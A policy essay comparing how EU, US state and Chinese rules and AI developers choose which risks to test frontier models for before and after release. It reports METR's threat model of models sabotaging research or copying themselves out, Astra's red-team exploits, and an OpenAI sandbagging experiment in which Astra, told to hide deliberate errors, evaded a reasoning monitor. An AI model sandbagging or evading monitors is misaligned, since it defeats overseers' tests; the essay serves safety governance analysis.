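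Quantity is a poor guide to how dangerous each unit is. REACH partly allowed for this when it set deadlines for chemicals already on the market. Substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm had the earliest deadline even at one tonne a year, while most others at that level had seven and a half more years. For AI, the number of users would be a reasonable trigger for testing how a system handles refunds, but a useless one for testing whether it helps with pathogens, because a single user is enough to cause the harm.

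REACH also counts tonnes separately for each manufacturer or importer, so ten companies that each make nine tonnes all stay below the 10-tonne band. A threshold based on each AI developer's number of users would similarly miss a flaw that many small developers share. More generally, the chemicals law is weak on combined exposure. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports that chemists want regulators to account for substances that are each within their safety limits but exceed a safe total together. No major changes to REACH are expected soon.

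### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it is wrong to assume powerful AI becomes dangerous only when customers get it, as drug, device and chemical rules mostly assume about their products. A test before sale is early enough for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who use it, but an AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

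METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model's weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The third could happen even during training. A test just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. Stopping work also does little to prevent theft, because the weights still exist after training ends. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

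The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harm of this kind because, according to CSIS, OpenAI was still evaluating the models responsible internally.

METR recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, METR says, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends better security, monitoring inside the company, and public policies on how developers will respond to the dangers they find.

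The formula shows how much testing late can reduce a test's expected gain. Suppose 40 per cent of the harm in the pathogen case would come from theft or misuse before release. A test at release could then prevent at most the other 60 per cent, and its expected gain would fall from $47.5 million to $28.5 million. Running the same test before internal use would recover the $19 million difference, assuming it worked equally well on the earlier version of the model.

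That assumption is often wrong, which is one reason to test again at release. A model may gain abilities late in training, and an early test can't measure the refusals, classifiers and tools that the developer adds afterwards. Release also gives far more people access, including criminals. METR accepts that testing at release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by outside users and the spread of knowledge about weapons, and considers it probably necessary. A requirement to test at release is also easier to enforce, because everyone can see when a company releases a model, while outsiders may not know when its staff started using one.

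Later changes can call for further tests. UK AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer gives it new tools or significantly updates it, and when outside advances let users do more with it. For example, new software for running agents could make an unchanged older model more dangerous. CSIS recommends that US agencies buying frontier systems require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs.

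Repeating the full test every time would be expensive. In the pathogen case, each round costs an expected $10 million in fees and false alarms. UK AISI instead starts with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting, and reserves the most intensive work, which can take several weeks, for worrying or surprising results. This is practical only because the first tests are quick, and UK AISI acknowledges that they have low accuracy. It does not yet know how often they miss a danger that a more thorough test would find.

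## What do laws and codes require to be tested?

Laws and codes now make some of these choices for developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that every signatory must assess. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to write and publish their own plans. A Chinese national standard lists 31 risks and sets pass marks for a model's answers.

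| | EU code | California, New York and Illinois | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the risks | The code names four, and the developer looks for others | The law defines "catastrophic risk", and the developer sets the thresholds | The standard lists 31 |
| Who designs the tests | The developer | The developer | The standard sets the number of questions and the pass marks, and the tester writes the questions |
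| What an assessor can check | Full test results, which go to the EU's AI Office | Whether the developer published a plan and followed it | Counts and pass rates |
| What falls to monitoring | New evidence about the risks after release | Incidents, which the developer must report | Attacks on the model, repeated misuse and complaints |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | California's law is in force, and the other two start on 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 November 2025 |

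### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. Developers can meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

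The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with testing. Under Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4, every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model makes much easier to cause or much more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
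- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must test the model for each risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measures 3.2 and 3.4). It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached (Measure 4.1). An assessor can confirm that a developer has defined tiers and applied them. But because each developer decides where its tiers begin, two developers with equally capable models may reach different conclusions about whether those models are too dangerous to release.

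Signatories must also look for further risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. Signatories then decide which of the risks they find are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale (Appendix 1.2). Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk, and they should, because both limit what monitoring can prevent.

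The appendix does not mention how hard a harm is to notice, which matters just as much. The rule about advanced capabilities could also exclude many risks. A hiring model can discriminate without being especially capable, so a developer could reasonably conclude that bias in hiring is not a systemic risk, however many applicants it affects. The developer must describe to the AI Office how it identified risks (Measure 7.3), but the code doesn't expressly require it to give a reason for each risk it rejected.

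### When signatories must test

The code requires a developer to do a full assessment before putting a model on the market (Measure 1.2). The developer must repeat it if something seriously undermines the original case for safety, such as new tools, a serious incident or a better testing method (Measure 7.6). If the developer deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must reassess the model before customers get the changed version.

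Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance (Measures 1.1 and 1.2). A trigger could be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a wider group of users. For example, a developer might run automated tests each time training compute doubles, and again before staff start using the model. These tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. This partly answers METR's objection that testing at release comes too late, but only if the developer chooses early triggers, and the code sets no minimum number of triggers.

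For the full tests, testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers would (Appendix 3.2). They must also have adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards (Appendix 3.4). The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas some outside testers now get only a few days. But the code sets no token budget, and for cyber tasks that budget alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

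### Relief for similar models and smaller firms

A developer can skip some of the work on a risk, including the use of outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model (Appendix 2). The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

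This is a sensible way to save money, because a full test of a weaker model rarely reveals a new danger. Oddly, any model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. That probably does little harm, since a model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is now far behind the most capable. Gradual drift is a bigger concern. If a developer compares each model with the previous one, and each is 2 per cent better, the model after ten steps is about 22 per cent better than the original. The appendix requires a safety margin for uncertainty but doesn't expressly require a comparison with the first model in the series.

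Otherwise, both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model (Appendix 3.5). The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. If the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while qualified testers are scarce, but a developer that offers evaluators unattractive terms might easily qualify for it.

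Smaller firms must test for the same four risks as larger firms, but the principle of proportionality allows them simpler procedures. They may give less detail in their reports (Commitment 7) and put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee (Measure 8.1). They can also ask the AI Office for support with monitoring and outside evaluations (Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5). Exempting them from the tests would make little sense, because a small company's model can help someone develop a pathogen as well as a large company's can.

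### What the EU leaves to monitoring

Measure 3.5 of the code requires developers to monitor their models after release but lets them choose how. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums, and logging that protects privacy. A developer that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too. The code sets no minimum catch rate or response time, so an assessor can confirm that monitoring exists but has no agreed way to decide whether it is good enough.

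The same measure also requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators may find dangers that the developer's staff missed, but customers will already have the model by then.

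The AI Office can check much more than the public can. It receives a report, unredacted except for anything that national security law protects, with all the relevant test results and at least five random examples from each relevant test (Measures 7.3 and 7.7). If a bug or refusal spoiled a tenth of the runs in a test, five random examples would have a 41 per cent chance of including a spoiled run. The office can ask for more examples, so five is a reasonable start if it has staff with time to read them.

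### Three states that let developers write their own plans

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten topics, including how they set capability thresholds, when they add safeguards, how they use outside assessors and how they manage risks from their own staff's use of the model.

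The law does not require any particular test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set no particular standards for the plans and required developers only to explain their approach. The final law works the same way. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

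The legislature did decide which harms the plans have to address. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
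- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If restaurants' AI assistants gave wrong answers about peanuts that killed 60 people in 60 separate incidents, the deaths would not count under this definition. Manipulation is not on the list, although the EU requires every signatory to assess it. The definition also appears to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal uses a model but directs each step, because it covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful oversight. The EU's definition of cyber offence includes such attacks if they are large and sophisticated.

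An assessor can check whether a developer has published a framework and followed it, but comparing developers is harder because California lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests, even though its legislators declared that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Developers also have a reason to promise little, because failing to keep a promise can break the law. The financial pressure to comply is modest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

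New York's law is similar but somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. That office could improve the law a lot by specifying how much detail is enough.

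Illinois goes furthest by requiring independent audits of large developers. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later.

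The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, requires the developer to hire an auditor each year who has expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

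An audit is better than taking the company's word for it, but the auditor checks whether the developer kept to the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer could set its threshold for cyberattacks too high, follow its framework perfectly, and still pass the audit.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

All these laws and the EU code also require developers to report serious incidents, although the deadlines vary widely.

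| | EU code (Measure 9.3) | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
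| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

New York and Illinois require reports of far fewer incidents than the EU code, even though their rules look strictest. A later analysis by the California State Assembly records that the state's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, and New York and Illinois adopted the same definitions. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported in any of the three states. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

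None of these deadlines makes developers discover problems sooner. A developer that takes 60 days to notice an incident can still meet the 72-hour deadline by telling the authorities 63 days after the incident happened.

### The federal proposals

Congress could replace much of this state law. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block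 unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and unfinished bills will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Meanwhile, Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

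### China's question banks

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is much more specific about tests. It is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the official registration of AI services that could shape public opinion. Its Appendix A lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, nine kinds of discrimination, infringement of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The list does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control.

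The tester builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

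The third bank stops a company from making its model look safe by making it useless, because a model that refused every question would pass the second test but fail the third.

The 90 per cent test serves its purpose quite well. With 1,000 questions from a large bank, a model that gives acceptable answers 88 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing, while one at 92 per cent has about a 99 per cent chance. The test also takes little labour. People can check 1,000 answers in about 33 hours at two minutes each.

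But a pass is weak evidence that a model handles any single risk well. The standard requires only 20 questions on each of the seven ways to violate other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy. That makes 140 questions in a bank of 2,000, or 7 per cent. A model could therefore answer all 140 unacceptably and the rest properly, and still score about 93 per cent.

A pass also doesn't rule out rare or deliberate harm, because a model can fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. If each risky question has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting a bad answer, someone who asks ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer. The score doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because most users don't ask questions designed to provoke a bad answer. Two companies can both report 90 per cent after using questions of very different difficulty,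 because the standard sets the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions themselves.

The standard leaves attacks and persistent misuse to monitoring. Providers must watch users' inputs for attacks (section 5.3), set rules for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service (section 6.5). They must also reassess safety after important updates. According to a note with the English translation, fierce competition and the rapid release of new models in China cast doubt on how enforceable the more stringent measures are.

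### Fixed tests or "trust but verify"?

Fixed tests are attractive because everyone knows what they require. A small company can work out what compliance will cost before it starts, and an inspector can count failures without being an AI expert. If the regulator supplies the questions, companies also can't choose a test because they expect to pass it. But a fixed test covers only the dangers its authors thought of, and companies may train their models to pass it without making them safer. It can also become too easy within a year or two, as routine cyber tests already have.

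*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, makes the case for letting companies manage their own risks while government checks their claims. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, society may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 tries to reduce this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. It lets them design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims.

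This is a good argument for letting developers design tests of fast-changing dangers such as cyberattacks. It is less convincing for bias or false medical advice, which occur often enough for a regulator to measure with a fixed set of questions. The argument also depends on checking developers' work, and California has so far relied more on trusting them. The state receives summaries of some risk assessments and reports of a narrow range of incidents, and SB 53 requires no independent audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They also list the frameworks' level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

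A state could keep the flexibility of SB 53 and still make developers easier to compare by requiring every large developer to run a few common tests alongside the ones it designs itself. Each developer would run the common tests with the same token budget and number of attempts. At publicly recorded prices for agent testing, this would cost each developer a tiny fraction of its revenue. The common tests would need to be replaced regularly, but even an ageing test can show that a company's model is much more dangerous than its published framework suggests.

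## How do AI companies decide which risks to test?

Outside China, the law leaves developers much of the choice about which risks to test. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit rule for choosing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring a dangerous capability before each major release only if the risk meets all five of the framework's criteria.

### OpenAI's five criteria

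The table gives an example of what each criterion would exclude. OpenAI took nuclear weapons off its main list, but the other examples are only illustrations.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the AI capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody can explain step by step |
| Measurable | Testers have, or can build, a test that closely tracks the potential for the harm | Nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study without classified information |
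| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Wrong allergy answers that kill 60 people |
| Net new | The same people could not have done the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | A fraud that criminals already ran just as cheaply without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Overcharging that a shop can refund |

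These criteria include many of the same factors as the formula for choosing between testing and monitoring. Severity corresponds to H, the harm if nobody intervenes. The fifth criterion covers harms that monitoring can do little about, and measurability concerns how good the test is. Probability plays a much smaller role, because a risk counts as plausible once somebody can describe how it would happen.

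A checklist also can't weigh one factor against another. Suppose one danger has a 30 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $300 billion. The first has an expected loss of $15 billion, 500 times the second's $30 million. Yet only the second is severe enough for OpenAI's list. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, but its promise to hold back a model until the safeguards are good enough applies only to risks on the list.

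The fifth criterion has a different weakness. It depends on whether anyone could repair a harm, but not on whether anyone would notice it. A company can correct a biased hiring model in an afternoon, so the bias would probably not meet this criterion even if it went undetected for ten years.

### Tracked and research categories

Risks that meet all five criteria become OpenAI's "tracked categories", which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing ways to cause severe harm much easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. For biology, this means helping someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. A model at the Critical threshold creates new ways to cause severe harm, such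 as helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, and needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI calls five other risks "research categories". Some, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, are hard to measure. Others do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against tracked risks. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. For all five, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, work on better tests, review the evidence periodically and publish summaries where feasible. It does not promise to test for them at every release.

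### From automated tests to deep dives

OpenAI tests for tracked risks in stages. It first runs automated tests, setting in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

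OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the automated stage works for biology. One test has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set its warning score at 31 per cent, roughly what the best fifth of experts achieve. Astra scored 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. On another test, about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 45.4 per cent even with refusals counted as correct, below the warning score of 54 per cent. Astra passed the warning score on three of the four tests for the High threshold, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

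For cybersecurity, the automated tests were not enough. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. But a perfect score can't show how much further a model's abilities go, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

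Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and, separately, gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

The staged approach worked here because the automated results were alarming. If automated results stay below the warning scores, the advisory group may stop there, so a danger the tests miss might never get a deep dive. OpenAI reduces this risk by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and by treating the results as a lower limit on the model's abilities.

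### What has changed since August 2026

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and better reflect what future models can do.

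OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework yet. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. The announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November do not include a new Preparedness Framework, so the five criteria and three tracked categories still seem to apply.

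OpenAI's practice has changed more than its written rule. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The written rule still treats much of the behaviour that worries OpenAI, such as a model undermining its safeguards, as only a research category. The company began testing for this behaviour more strictly after the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that the criteria had set the threshold for this risk too high.

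### The case of persuasion

OpenAI's framework once tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a dangerous scale. The 2025 version stopped tracking it and did not make it a research category. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations.

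Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release.

The EU's code then made it harder to leave the subject out, because every signatory must assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets such rules, covers all four of the code's risks. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it sets out three tiers of capability. For manipulation it has none. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests before it. The code requires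 measurable tiers for every systemic risk that a developer identifies, so the published document appears to fall short on manipulation. (It is only a summary, and the version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.)

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold is still in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from April 2026 and appears to be the current one. The definition has no number for "substantially", so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

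The company has also developed a test, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, explicitly in one and non-explicitly in the other. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again, observe what people do and debrief them. The company looks at both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. It calls its threshold "exploratory", so both companies consider the science immature, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime.

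### What the experiments say about that choice

Two experiments published after OpenAI's governance framework provide better evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from UK AISI and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a slower kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 participants. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

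Both teams measured persuasion in real people, which weakens the argument that it is too difficult to test. But the gap between 21 points for open persuasion and 1 point for covert persuasion supports OpenAI's caution about tests before release. A developer that measured open persuasion and assumed covert persuasion worked equally well would have overestimated the covert effect by a factor of about 20.

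The choice also depends on how many people a test needs and how long it takes. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, measuring a shift in opinion to within one percentage point takes about 38,000 people, though researchers can manage with fewer if they also record each person's opinion beforehand. Keeping that many people in an eight-week study before every release would be hard to justify. Measuring the effect of one open conversation to within five points takes only about 1,500 people, and the developer could finish in days.

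Monitoring doesn't fill the gap as well as OpenAI suggests. It can catch an influence operation that uses many accounts to produce political posts, but it is much less likely to catch a chatbot that gradually nudges its own users, because classifiers and complaints tend to miss slow harms. The best reason to worry less about covert persuasion is that its measured effect was small, though that result covers only one policy over eight weeks. Even a small effect could matter at scale. If a one-point effect means that one person in 100 changes sides, a chatbot with 50 million users would change the views of 500,000 people.

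On this evidence, Google DeepMind's approach is better for open persuasion, where the effect is large and a test is affordable. For covert persuasion, it seems reasonable to leave most of the work until after release, provided someone runs long studies and doesn't rely on classifiers alone.

OpenAI still has a good argument about severity, because neither experiment comes close to showing that a persuasive model would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU's code treats distorting the beliefs of a large population as a harm in itself, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as severe, and no experiment can settle that.

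### How other companies choose

METR compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. The table uses its account of Anthropic's and Meta's policies at that time.

| Company | How it chooses | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Applies five criteria, all of which a risk must meet | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
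| Anthropic | Identifies abilities that would require stronger protections than it already has | CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research, cyber operations |
| Meta | Starts with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons |

The methods differ more than the results. All four companies start from severe harm, so all four cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.

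The wording can still make a large difference. If a rival's free model already gave the same help with an attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack. OpenAI took some ideas for its criteria from Meta's framework, but it compares each danger with those posed by the tools of 2021, so a danger remains "net new" no matter how many AI models can cause it. OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

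Companies that set a lower severity threshold list different risks. Cohere's policy covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers both manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. A company can therefore choose to include such harms in a safety policy.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same 12 companies' policies. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each company's score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so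 unrealistic standards alone don't explain the low scores.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies focus on fixed categories. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

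The scores are based on what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Cohere probably scored low partly because its policy, as METR notes, emphasises risks in particular fields of use, while the grading was based on plans against catastrophes. Some policies, including Google DeepMind's, have changed since they were scored.

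### Does "measurable" leave the least understood risks untested?

The low scores for finding unknown risks strengthen an objection to OpenAI's second criterion. People usually understand a new danger poorly at first and have no good test for it, so a company that tests only for what it can already measure will leave out the dangers it knows least about. It also has little incentive to build a test, because if the test worked, the company would have to use it at every release and perhaps delay a product.

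A crude test can be worth running if it is cheap and rarely raises false alarms, as long as the developer does not report a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being present, and a crude test detects 30 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where the danger is absent. An alarm raises the chance that the danger is present to 40 per cent, which would justify an in-depth investigation. A pass lowers that chance only to about 7.6 per cent, so the test can be worse than none if people take a pass as proof of safety.

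Another reply is that research categories keep poorly understood risks in view, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to.

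That research was valuable, and OpenAI published it even though its framework did not require a test. But it raises doubts about the tests for the tracked categories, because a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons is only valid if the model performs as well as it can. Even the tracked risks can be measured only imperfectly, so imperfect measurement is a poor reason to leave another risk off the list entirely.

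The reply does not help with persuasion, because OpenAI has not made persuasion a research category. Doing so would take few resources, since OpenAI would only have to work on a test and periodically review new evidence, such as the two experiments from 2026.

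## How do overlooked harms get onto the list?

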